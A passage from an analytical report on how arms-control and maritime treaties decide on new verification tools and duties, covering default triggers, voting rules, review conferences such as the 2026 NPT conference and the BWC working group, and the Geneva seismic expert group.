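A state had two chances to block an Open Skies sensor, first in the commission and again at certification. Certification served a good purpose, since a host is entitled to know that the camera overhead is the one it agreed to. But the attending states had to agree on the result, which turned a factual check into another political decision. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states settle the political question once, when the Conference approves the equipment list. The host then only has to confirm that the equipment is what was approved, which it can do by checking a serial number and a seal.

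Consensus also meant that unrelated disputes could block decisions on sensors. Turkey's objection was to Cyprus, but the camera rules had to go through the same commission. A two-thirds voting rule would have prevented this, but Russia and the United States might not have joined a treaty that let other parties approve new sensors for flights over their bases. Both might have accepted a narrower rule that required consensus for new types of sensor and higher limits, but only a qualified majority for replacing equipment within the existing limits.

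In all three arrangements, hosts worried more about what else a device might pick up than about whether it worked. Open Skies limited the detail in images, and the chemical inspectors used software that reports only matches. A host can check a limit on detail fairly easily by flying the camera over painted bars and measuring the result. Software is harder to check because the instrument still measures everything in the sample, so the host has to trust that the program hides all but the matches and that nobody can recover the hidden data later.

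## Duties that start on a date or when technology is ready

If the parties agree at signature on what triggers a duty, a commission cannot block it by failing to decide. The trigger can be a calendar date, an official finding that the necessary technology is available, or a request by one party that starts a countdown. Arms treaties have used dates. Maritime treaties provide good examples of the other two triggers, in which governments had to settle when ships would clean their ballast water and burn cleaner fuel, and when companies could mine the ocean floor.

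### Chemical plants from the fourth year

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1997 with weapons stockpiles and plants that handled chemicals on the treaty's lists. Thousands of other factories make unlisted organic chemicals, and some could use their equipment to make weapons. Part IX of the Convention's Verification Annex covers these "other chemical production facilities". A site qualifies if, in the previous year, it made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or if one of its plants made more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

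Each party had to declare these sites within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force for it. Under paragraph 22, as reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspections would start at the beginning of the fourth year after the treaty's entry into force, unless the Conference of the parties decided otherwise at its regular session in the third year. Because inspections would start by default, opponents would have needed a two-thirds majority, or 80 of 120 votes, to stop them. The Conference did not decide otherwise, and inspections began in 2000.

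The delay let the parties learn from simpler work first. For the same third-year session, the Director-General had to report on the inspectors' experience with listed chemicals and on the declarations from the other plants. A bad report could have helped opponents gather votes, but the inspections did not require anyone to approve it.

The drafters also limited the inspections that would start automatically. Each may last only 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, the host gets at least 120 hours' notice, and no site receives more than two a year. A further cap covers these sites together with plants making the chemicals on the treaty's third list. Each year, a state receives at most three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A state with 100 sites therefore receives at most eight a year. The ceiling of 20 applies from 340 sites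 upwards, so in a country with 1,000 sites, the average site would be inspected at most once every 50 years. These limits probably made the automatic start easier to accept, but they also made the duty much lighter.

The programme is still running. The inspectorate planned 241 industrial inspections a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, most of them at these other plants. The pandemic reduced the number, and the plan for 2024 and 2025 was 200 a year, including 130 at the other plants. States still file the yearly declarations from which inspectors choose sites. OPCW (2026) counted 66 parties that declared relevant activities for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, and six that reported none. These figures cover all industrial declarations, not just those under Part IX.

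Part IX also left two smaller decisions to that third-year session. The Conference could decide how to divide inspections between the phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine plants and the rest. If it did not, the inspectorate would use its own judgement. The Conference also had to decide how states could propose sites for inspection, but the annex set no default for this. The parties failed to agree for years, during which the inspectorate selected sites without using such proposals.

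### Aerial inspections without a number

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also specified when aerial inspections would begin, but they never did.

Article XIV, in the text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1993), gives each party the right to conduct "an agreed number of aerial inspections" and obliges parties with territory in the area to accept them. The right would begin after a 120-day period for checking that states had made their promised cuts. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* says this period followed an initial 120 days of inspections and three years of reductions. The flights were due to start in 1996, about 44 months after the treaty took effect. Further talks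 were to set the number of flights and all the other rules, and Article XVIII required the parties to "seek to conclude" those talks by a European security meeting in Helsinki in 1992.

The Soviet government had seemed open to aerial inspections. In March 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered them among other measures and said in a speech, quoted in FAS's *Inspections and Verification*, that there was "no verification measure which we would not be ready to consider". Dunay, who was legal adviser to the Hungarian delegation, recalls in *Open Skies* that the United States and Canada expected flights to replace 25 to 30 per cent of ground inspections and persuaded NATO to propose an aerial protocol in June 1990. Germany and Britain feared that such a complicated subject would delay the whole treaty. The Warsaw Pact's paper followed in August but did not specify who would own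 the aircraft, which sensors they could carry, how many flights each state would accept or who would see the results.

The negotiators gave up on a full set of rules but left the promise in the text. A later NATO draft included a bracketed note that details of the regime "will be developed". The right was incomplete because the parties had not agreed how many flights a state could demand. A state also could not easily accuse another party of a breach, because the duty to "seek to conclude" the talks only required the parties to try.

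The follow-on talks ended on time, in July 1992, with an agreement on troop numbers. The OSCE's *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces* (1992) records that this agreement ended the negotiating mandate. The talks that were supposed to write the flight rules therefore closed almost four years before the flights were due. The parties could still have written the rules in the treaty's Joint Consultative Group, but it worked by consensus, and any improvement beyond minor technical or administrative matters also had to go through the amendment procedure.

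Four months earlier, governments had signed the Treaty on Open Skies, which also provided for flights over one another's territory. It covered Soviet territory east of the Urals, which the 1990 European forces treaty did not. This mattered because the Soviet Union had moved about 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces there shortly before signing the forces treaty. Dunay argues that leaving flights out of that treaty made Open Skies more important. Open Skies in turn probably reduced the pressure to finish the forces treaty's flight rules. But Open Skies did not enter into force until 2002, about six years after the aerial inspections promised in the forces treaty should have started.

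In 1999 the parties agreed on a revised forces treaty. Its Article XIV, in the text on the OSCE website, has no paragraph on aerial inspections. Graef explains in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that the revision never took effect because NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. The original promise of aerial inspections, whose number had still not been set, was therefore still in the treaty when Russia withdrew in November 2023 and the NATO members suspended their participation.

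A default rule that applied until the parties agreed on something better could have made the promise usable. In the treaty's final inspection period, the number of ground inspections each state had to accept per year was 15 per cent of its listed units and sites, so a state with 200 of them would accept 30. The drafters could have let inspectors exchange, for example, five of those 30 visits for flights in an aircraft supplied by the host, with ordinary cameras as the only sensors. The treaty already required something similar on a smaller scale, since the host had to provide inspectors with a helicopter at sites larger than 20 square kilometres.

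### Ballast water and the search for a working filter

Ships take in seawater to stay stable and pump it out elsewhere, often with living organisms that harm local wildlife and fisheries. The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 requires ships to treat this water. Its performance standard allows fewer than ten living organisms of 50 micrometres or more per cubic metre of discharged water, and also limits smaller organisms and certain bacteria. In 2004 no treatment system had official approval under this standard.

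The drafters set dates anyway, starting in 2009 for new ships with smaller capacity and in 2016 for the last existing ships. Regulation D-5 also required the environment committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, to hold a review at least three years before the earliest date and determine whether suitable technology existed. The committee had to consider the technology's safety, environmental effects, practicability, cost and biological effectiveness, as well as the economic effects on developing countries.

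Under Regulation D-5, the duty would begin on the set dates whether or not the committee found that a suitable system existed, unless the parties amended those dates. This default favoured the environment, but it could have left shipowners legally obliged to install equipment that they could not buy.

The reviews in 2006 and 2007 left it unclear whether shipyards could get enough approved systems for ships built in 2009. The parties could not amend the dates because the Convention was not yet in force, so in 2007 the IMO's Assembly passed a resolution recommending that governments give those ships until 2011 at the latest. Norway approved the first system in 2008, and by 2010 the committee was satisfied that enough technology was available for that year's new ships.

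The finding still had no binding effect because the Convention was not yet in force. It needed 30 parties with at least 35 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, and it did not reach that share until September 2016. Meanwhile, shipowners worried that the approval tests were too weak and that they could install an approved system at great expense, then fail a port inspection. In 2013 the Assembly recommended another delay. After the Convention entered into force in September 2017, the parties amended the schedule to give the last existing ships until 8 September 2024.

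The final deadline came about eight years after the original one. Missing technology explains the first delay better than the later ones, which were due more to slow ratification, cost and distrust of the approval tests. The IMO tightened those tests in 2016 and made them mandatory in 2019. Since June 2022, ships have also had to test a newly installed system's discharge, because a system that works in a laboratory may fail on board.

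Regulation D-5 required a review of whether appropriate technology was available, but "available" can mean that a prototype works, that several firms sell approved systems, or that shipyards can fit them to tens of thousands of ships. Treatment systems reached these stages years apart. A drafter who wants a duty to start once technology is found to be available would have to state which stage counts.

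### Cleaner fuel by 2020 or 2025

In 2008 the IMO wrote a tighter clause for ship fuel, cutting the permitted sulphur content from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent in most of the world's seas on 1 January 2020. Burning sulphur produces gases that damage lungs and cause acid rain. Refineries could make the cleaner fuel, but nobody knew whether they would make enough.

The regulation therefore required a review to be completed by 2018, in which a group of experts would examine supply, demand and market trends. If the parties then decided that ships could not comply by 2020, the limit would start on 1 January 2025. Otherwise, the 2020 date would stand. The review could thus delay the duty by five years, but could not cancel it or reopen negotiation about the date.

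The IMO finished the review early. A study led by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft concluded that refineries could supply enough fuel in 2020, but a rival study for shipping and oil industry groups predicted a shortfall. In October 2016 the parties kept the 2020 date, which gave refineries and shipowners more than three years to prepare. Waiting until 2018 might have caused the predicted shortfall, because refiners would have had little time to invest after learning the date.

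The limit took effect on time. Ships could also comply by burning the older fuel and cleaning their exhaust with a device called a scrubber. A captain who could not find compliant fuel could report the problem, and the IMO received only 55 such reports in 2020. Because a few ships could report a local shortage, the parties did not have to postpone the rule for everyone.

It is hard to prove what fuel a ship burned in the middle of an ocean, so in October 2018 governments agreed to ban ships without scrubbers from even carrying high-sulphur fuel for their own use. From March 2020, when the ban took effect, an inspector in port could establish a violation by testing the fuel in the tank.

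### How tacit acceptance works at sea

These changes took effect quickly because shipping treaties use tacit acceptance for technical rules. Under the older method, a change bound nobody until enough governments had formally accepted it, so it could fail without opposition if officials didn't complete the paperwork. The parties to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to enter into force.

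The 1974 version of that treaty reversed the burden, and other shipping treaties followed. For an annex of the main pollution treaty, which contains the fuel rule, the process runs as follows:

1. At a meeting of the IMO's environment committee, two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the amendment.
2. The committee sets a date, at least ten months later, on which the parties will be taken to have accepted it.
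3. Before that date any party may object. The amendment fails only if at least a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later, except for parties that have declined it or declared that they must first approve it expressly.

The Ballast Water Management Convention has a similar rule, which gives parties 12 months to object and has no tonnage test. The parties adopted the convention's revised schedule in April 2018, and it took effect in October 2019.

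A government can still opt out under tacit acceptance, but in shipping it gains little, because inspectors at foreign ports apply the rules to its ships anyway. Arms control lacks this pressure, because a state that opts out of a new detector can keep its depots closed and doesn't have to send its tanks and warheads through foreign ports. An arms treaty that used tacit acceptance would probably have to remove the right to opt out or penalize states that use it, for example by denying them the right to use the detector in other countries.

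### Nauru starts a two-year clock

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Under a 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for permission to mine can require the Authority's Council to finish adopting the necessary regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application, using whatever rules and principles exist.

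Nauru, a Pacific island state, triggered the deadline in mid-2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of a Canadian firm now called The Metals Company. The Council had not adopted regulations when the deadline passed on 9 July 2023. It has to adopt them by consensus, and its members disagreed about environmental protection, payments and whether to allow mining at all. They then aimed to finish in 2025 but missed that date too.

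The default did not lead to mining either, because it applies only to a pending application and Nauru's company did not submit one to the Authority when the deadline passed. Governments also disagreed about the words "consider and provisionally approve". Some read them as an instruction to approve, while others argued that a duty to consider an application must include the power to reject it. The Council stated in 2023 that commercial mining should not take place without regulations, but it could not remove the clause from the 1994 agreement.

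In 2025 The Metals Company applied for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and so does not accept the control of the International Seabed Authority. At the start of 2026 the Authority's Council had still not agreed on regulations, no company had applied to the Authority for commercial mining, and around 40 governments supported a ban or a pause. That January the United States combined its procedures for exploration and mining permits, which shortened the process for getting a permit without the Authority's approval.

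Nauru's request led the Council to move the regulations to the top of its agenda and hold many more meetings on them. But the deadline could not ensure consensus. It gave opponents of mining no reason to compromise unless they believed that the default would really lead to approval. Supporters likewise had an incentive to wait if they expected better terms from the default than from the negotiations.

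### When blocking needs the votes

Under reverse voting, a proposal goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Reverse voting governed the start of the chemical plant inspections, and the same Convention uses a stricter version for challenge inspections, in which one party asks inspectors to visit a suspicious site in another. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This requires 31 votes, three-quarters of all 41 members.

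By contrast, the test-ban treaty's council needs 30 of its 51 votes to start an inspection. Suppose each member of both councils supports a given inspection with probability one half, independently of the others. The test-ban council would then approve it about 13 per cent of the time, and the chemical council would stop it less than one time in a thousand. Abstentions and absences in effect count against the inspection under the test-ban rule and for it under the chemical rule.

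Even with a favourable voting rule, a party must first request an inspection. No party requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared a retaliatory request, a false alarm or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

The seabed agreement also uses reverse voting for mining plans, though not for regulations, so a recommended plan is harder to block than the rules it would follow. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of its groups of states, reject it. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

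### Why unanimity becomes harder with numbers

The effect of a voting rule depends heavily on the number of parties. Suppose that each party agrees to a new verification tool with probability 0.98, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all *n* parties agree is 0.98 to the power of *n*:

| Parties | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 190 | 2% |

With 190 parties, a proposal that almost everyone favours would therefore fail 98 times out of 100. Under a rule like that of the Ballast Water Management Convention, which blocks a proposal only if more than a third of parties object, 64 parties would have to object. Only about four would be expected to, so the proposal would almost certainly pass. Even if each party had only a 0.75 probability of agreeing, it would pass more than 99 per cent of the time.

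The 22 signatories of the European forces treaty would have about a 64 per cent chance of agreeing unanimously on one question. The Warsaw Pact's paper on aerial inspections had left four questions open: aircraft ownership, sensors, flight numbers and the sharing of results. If each required a separate unanimous decision, the chance of settling all four would fall to about 17 per cent.

The assumption that states decide independently is crude, because allies often vote together, which makes agreement easier. If 50 states formed five blocs that each voted as one, and each bloc agreed with probability 0.98, all five would agree about 90 per cent of the time. Negotiators can also change a proposal to satisfy a reluctant state. But a state that knows it has a veto may refuse to agree until it wins a concession on something else, as in the dispute over Cyprus that held up decisions on Open Skies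 cameras. The calculation is most useful as a warning against copying a consensus rule from a bilateral treaty into one open to all states.

### What made some triggers work

The chemical inspections and the fuel limit both started when their treaties required. The drafters had written each duty in full beforehand. Inspectors knew which chemical plants they could visit and for how long, and refiners knew the exact sulphur limit. When the date came, nobody had to negotiate further, and anyone who wanted a delay had to win a vote.

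The European forces treaty also set a starting point, but the procedures had to be written before the duty could start. Wide-area sampling, which needs approval from the IAEA's Board, has the same weakness. The test-ban treaty's noble gas rule sets a fixed goal, but a conference must still adopt the plan. The seabed rule set a deadline for the negotiation itself, and governments could interpret the default for a missed deadline in opposite ways.

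Drafting was only one reason for the different results. The chemical inspectorate already had staff, a budget and three years of experience in other plants, and the fuel rule relied on refining methods that companies had used for decades. For the promised flights over Europe, there was no agreed equipment and little political urgency after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. States may also be more willing to write a complete duty when they already understand the technology and intend to comply, so some of these triggers might have worked even with weaker wording.

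Ballast water is the hardest case to classify. The drafters wrote a complete standard with firm dates, but the parties postponed it repeatedly. A large majority that wants a delay can always override a default date, and it probably should when the equipment is not ready. The fuel rule's drafters handled this risk better by choosing the later date in advance. A government that doubted the supply of fuel could argue for 2025, but not for an indefinite delay.

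## Review conferences

Some treaties leave the question of new verification technology to a review conference, where all the parties meet, usually every five years, to assess how the treaty is working. If a treaty has no inspectorate or standing commission, this may be the only meeting at which the parties have to consider whether its verification methods are out of date.

At a review conference, the parties can issue a statement, agree on how to interpret a provision, set up a working group or ask officials for a report. They normally need an amendment to change anyone's duties. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons but does not provide for inspectors. Its parties have declared at successive conferences that the ban covers artificially created agents as well as natural ones, and they needed no amendment because the original wording was broad enough.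 A similar declaration could not oblige a laboratory to admit inspectors, because the convention contains no inspection duty to interpret.

Drafters can give a review conference more power by writing it into the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 the parties made it permanent, and no government had to ratify the extension because they had all accepted the procedure when they joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to this for verification tools. Its review conference is a special session of the ordinary Conference and has the same powers, including approving inspection equipment.

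### Technology in the review clauses

Four of the main arms treaties tell the reviewers to consider technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not.

| Treaty | First review | Later reviews | What reviewers must take into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article VIII | After five years | Every five years if a majority of parties asks | No mention of science or technology |
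| Seabed Arms Control Treaty (1971), Article VII | After five years | If a majority of the parties attending wants one | "any relevant technological developments" |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article XII | After five years, or earlier if a majority asks | Not specified | "any new scientific and technological developments" |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VIII | After five years and again after ten | Every five years unless the parties decide otherwise | "any relevant scientific and technological developments" |
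| Test-ban treaty (1996), Article VIII | Ten years after entry into force, unless a majority decides otherwise | At ten-year intervals, if the annual Conference so decides | "any new scientific and technological developments" |

A duty to "take into account" new technologies only requires a review conference to examine them. The conference could fulfil it by hearing one paper on new detectors and taking no further action.

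A treaty's institutions have mattered more than the wording of its review clause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review clause does not mention technology, but the IAEA updates its inspection methods anyway. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Scientific Advisory Board, which reports on new developments before each review. The Biological Weapons Convention has an almost identical review clause, but it has no such board and no inspectors who could use a new method.

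Some of the clauses are also not in use. The parties to the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, must decide on each conference separately and have held none since 1989. The test-ban treaty's first review cannot take place until ten years after the treaty enters into force, which has not happened. Under the text published by the CTBTO, the parties can call later reviews every ten years by a procedural decision, but holding one sooner requires a decision on substance, which is harder to pass.

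### The record

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held eleven review conferences. They agreed on a review of the treaty at four of them, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. The 1995 conference extended the treaty without agreeing on a review, and the other six ended with no substantive outcome. The latest failure, in May 2026, was the third in a row, which had never happened before, as Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, points out. Since 2010 the three treaties that hold regular reviews have fared as follows:

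| Year | Treaty | Outcome | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Non-Proliferation | Agreed review and action plan | Disarmament and the Middle East |
| 2011 | Biological | Agreed declaration; science became a standing topic of yearly meetings | Whether to reopen talks on verification |
| 2013 | Chemical | Agreed report | How to mention Syria |
| 2015 | Non-Proliferation | None | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
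| 2016 | Biological | Agreed declaration, but no programme of work | What to do between conferences |
| 2018 | Chemical | No agreed report | Chemical attacks in Syria and a new power to name the attackers |
| 2022 | Non-Proliferation | None | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2022 | Biological | Working group, but no declaration | Russian allegations about laboratories in Ukraine |
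| 2023 | Chemical | No agreed report | Syria again |
| 2026 | Non-Proliferation | None | Iran's nuclear programme |

The damage from a failed review conference depends on whether another body can act. The chemical convention's parties could not agree on a review in 2018, but a year later they added the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists at an ordinary annual session. After the 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that the legal obligations remained, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Elbahtimy finds such reassurance misguided because a treaty also depends on the political authority its parties give it. For verification, the damage is probably worst in the biological convention, which has no inspectorate or council to carry on without the conference.

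### How a quarrel over Iran stopped a reporting rule

The rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's conferences allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once efforts at consensus have failed, but the parties have never used it. In 2026 the custom of deciding by consensus sank a modest improvement in transparency that had nothing to do with the main dispute. It happened in these steps:

1. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, put every subject into one draft. Among the proposals was a rule that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty would present reports on their own conduct at interactive sessions in every review cycle.
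2. Delegations said what they could not accept, and Viet cut the draft from 13 pages to eight. The reporting rule shrank to the next cycle only, in a "private plenary".
3. The United States insisted on a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused it, and also objected that Viet had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.
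4. Since the draft was a package, the quarrel over one paragraph held up all the others. Viet decided not to put the text forward, so nobody had to block it in public.
5. The United States proposed adopting the seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, and China called the idea selective. Viet found no consensus on this either.
6. The old practice stayed in place, and the next conference meets in 2031.

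Observers disagree about how far the dispute over Iran caused the deadlock. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 as each deadlocked over one regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talk about disarmament. Viet told reporters that more than one section had caused difficulties, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. By the end, the draft contained so little that many of the treaty's usual supporters hardly cared whether it passed. A deal on Iran might therefore have exposed other objections. The reporting rule failed with the rest of the draft, although nobody at the close argued that the rule itself was unacceptable.

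Technical proposals are less likely to be adopted when a review conference must agree on all its subjects as a package, much as the four open questions made flights over Europe less likely. If a conference has a 90 per cent chance of settling each of seven unrelated subjects, it has only about a 48 per cent chance of settling them all, so a proposal for a detector that every party wants would fail more often than not.

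Packages also win support, however, because a government with little interest in verification may accept it in return for help with its laboratories. China's objection is therefore understandable, since a state that made concessions for the whole text loses what it was promised in return if the others keep only the parts they like. Parties that want to decide technical matters separately should agree to do so before the bargaining starts.

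### The biological convention's working group

Talks on a protocol to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, and for two decades the parties could not agree to reopen the subject. The 2006 review conference set up a small support unit in Geneva and a programme of yearly meetings. At the 2022 conference, some delegations called for negotiations on verification and others resisted, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on the convention's meetings. The conference created a working group, as the United States had proposed the year before.

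The parties could not agree on the declaration, with its usual article-by-article review of the convention, so they left it out and adopted only their decisions. In New York in 2026, the United States tried the same approach in the last hours of the conference and failed.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists the seven topics in the group's mandate: compliance and verification, scientific and technological developments, international cooperation, transparency, national laws, help for a state under attack, and organisation and finance. The group may consider legally binding measures. The 2022 conference also asked it to recommend how to set up two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and the other to promote cooperation. The group works by consensus and can only make recommendations, so the decisions are left to the next review conference, in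 2027.

The 2022 conference encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but the group's seventh session closed that December without a final report. The annual meeting of the parties followed. It was due to last three days but ended on the first, without substantive discussion, because Russia repeated procedural objections from the previous two years. About a dozen delegations spoke and none openly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). On the same day, the United States held a side event on its president's proposal to use AI to verify the convention. The proposal left many questions open.

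The science mechanism is the more advanced part of the group's draft. It borrows from the chemical convention's Scientific Advisory Board (CBW Events, *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections*, 2025). Experts would serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, and temporary groups could study particular questions. In August 2026 delegates agreed that a review group would report to the parties every year and that each review conference would receive a five-year compilation. They had not settled what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest.

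A United Nations transcript of the August session contains a draft paragraph under which the review conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate. If renewal needs consensus and the mandate otherwise expires, one state could end the mechanism by withholding its agreement. A rule that the mechanism continues unless the parties decide to end it would protect it from unrelated disputes.

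The draft offers less on verification. It proposes another working group, open to all parties, and lists possible topics for discussion. The United States questioned the references to legally binding arrangements, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates agreed on almost all of the list by the end of the August session. Even if they adopt everything, four years' work will have produced a mandate to keep discussing verification, with no method chosen or ready for testing.

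By late August delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks, and had five working days left. That figure overstates their progress, because all of the agreement was provisional until they adopted the whole report. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted informally. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had set aside some of the hardest questions, including how far the new bodies would themselves need consensus. Meyer also warned that any decision that only started a further process might have to wait for the 2032 review conference to take effect.

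The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had told them in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates were already openly asking whether to move the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

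### What conferences have achieved

Review conferences produced nearly all of the Biological Weapons Convention's transparency measures. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange data each year on high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and related research. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Because these were political agreements, not amendments to the convention, they did not need approval from any parliament. In most years, however, fewer than half of the parties have submitted their data, and nobody checks it.

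The 1991 conference also commissioned the expert study of verification methods carried out in 1992–93. Unusually, its decision required a special conference to examine the experts' report if a majority of the parties asked for one, so a few opponents could not keep the report from being considered. A majority did ask, and a paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994) records general support for a follow-up group.

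A conference also gives governments a deadline for taking a position. In 2026 the United States tried to remove language supporting the test-ban treaty from the draft, but most other states kept it in. The day before the conference closed, the United States, France and Britain issued a joint statement endorsing better monitoring that could detect nuclear tests of any size. The statement does not commit anyone to adopting a new sensor, but advocates of one can cite it later.

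### Shorter intervals and majority votes

When review conferences are held every five years, parties wait a long time to try again after one fails. One draft treaty on AI would hold them every three years. If each conference had the Non-Proliferation Treaty's success rate of four in eleven, independently of the others, the chance of at least one agreed review in 15 years would be about 74 per cent with a conference every five years and about 90 per cent with one every three.

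The real gain would be smaller because failures are not independent. The same governments bring the same disputes to successive meetings, as Russia did at three consecutive annual meetings of the biological convention. Frequent meetings also strain small delegations, some of which had only one person in the room in August 2026. A shorter interval helps most when the obstacle is missing evidence that experts can supply by the next meeting. Drafters who want a shorter interval should write it into the treaty, since changing the calendar later may require consensus. On the last full day before the 2026 conference closed, the Netherlands and other states proposed holding the next one in 2030, but too few others supported them.

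Majority voting would achieve more, but it could divide the parties. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let its inspectorate identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Syria refused to cooperate, but in 2020 the investigators named its air force as responsible, using samples, witness accounts and other evidence gathered elsewhere. The vote caused bitterness at the review conference five months later and helped prevent agreement on a report.

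That case suggests that majority voting is useful for adopting methods that work from outside an opposing state's territory. A detector for use inside a depot still requires that state to let inspectors in. Great powers would also resist majority voting on new inspections, as they probably would have for the Open Skies sensors, because they would be heavily outnumbered at a review conference. Delegates from 130 states took part in the 2026 nuclear conference, so a two-thirds majority would have been 87 votes if all had voted, and the Non-Aligned Movement alone has about 120 members.

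The nuclear-weapon states might accept a narrower rule that lets a majority commission a study, keep a scientific body running or call a special conference when the results arrive, as in 1991. Any new duty to admit inspectors would still go through the treaty's procedure for amendments or technical changes. A single state could then refuse a new detector without being able to stop the others from finding out whether it works.

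## Technical expert groups and joint trials

Governments have often asked groups of scientists from many countries to find out whether a verification method works. The scientists study or test methods together, before or after treaty talks, so that diplomats on all sides can argue from the same results. Each group reports to a conference or council, which decides whether to adopt its findings, ask for more work or ignore them.

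### The seismic experts and their three tests

In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to detect underground nuclear tests. They proposed a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring posts, but it was never built. Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that after a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate.

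On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament, created the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments appointed its members, who had to specify an international system for detecting and identifying earthquakes and explosions, including its stations, communications and data centres. They could not negotiate a test ban or judge whether anyone had broken one. The Conference gave the group a new mandate in August 1979, which was still in force twelve years later. The Conference had to approve each session, but the mandate did not need regular renewal.

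In its first full report, in March 1978, the group proposed that more than 50 observatories send short readings of every tremor, such as its arrival time and strength, to international data centres. The centres could then request the full recording of any event that looked important. Stations could not send everything because telex lines then carried about 80 bits a second. The group later tried out and revised this design in three large tests.

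| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary |
| Data | Short readings | Short readings and selected recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations, and others on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |

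In the first test, stations sent their readings over the weather services' network. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) found that it delivered the data intact in many parts of the world and that most of the group's procedures worked. But volunteers provided the stations, so they covered the globe unevenly. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), the test left out some communication routes that a real system would need.

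Delegations then disagreed about what the experts should do next. Some considered the group's work "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others replied that such matters were outside its technical responsibilities. The group recorded both views and continued its work.

Four months later the Soviet ambassador, Victor Israelyan, suggested using full digital recordings much more. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, connect this change with Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. Until then the Soviet Union and its allies had insisted on small steps, and for many years Soviet experts had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva.

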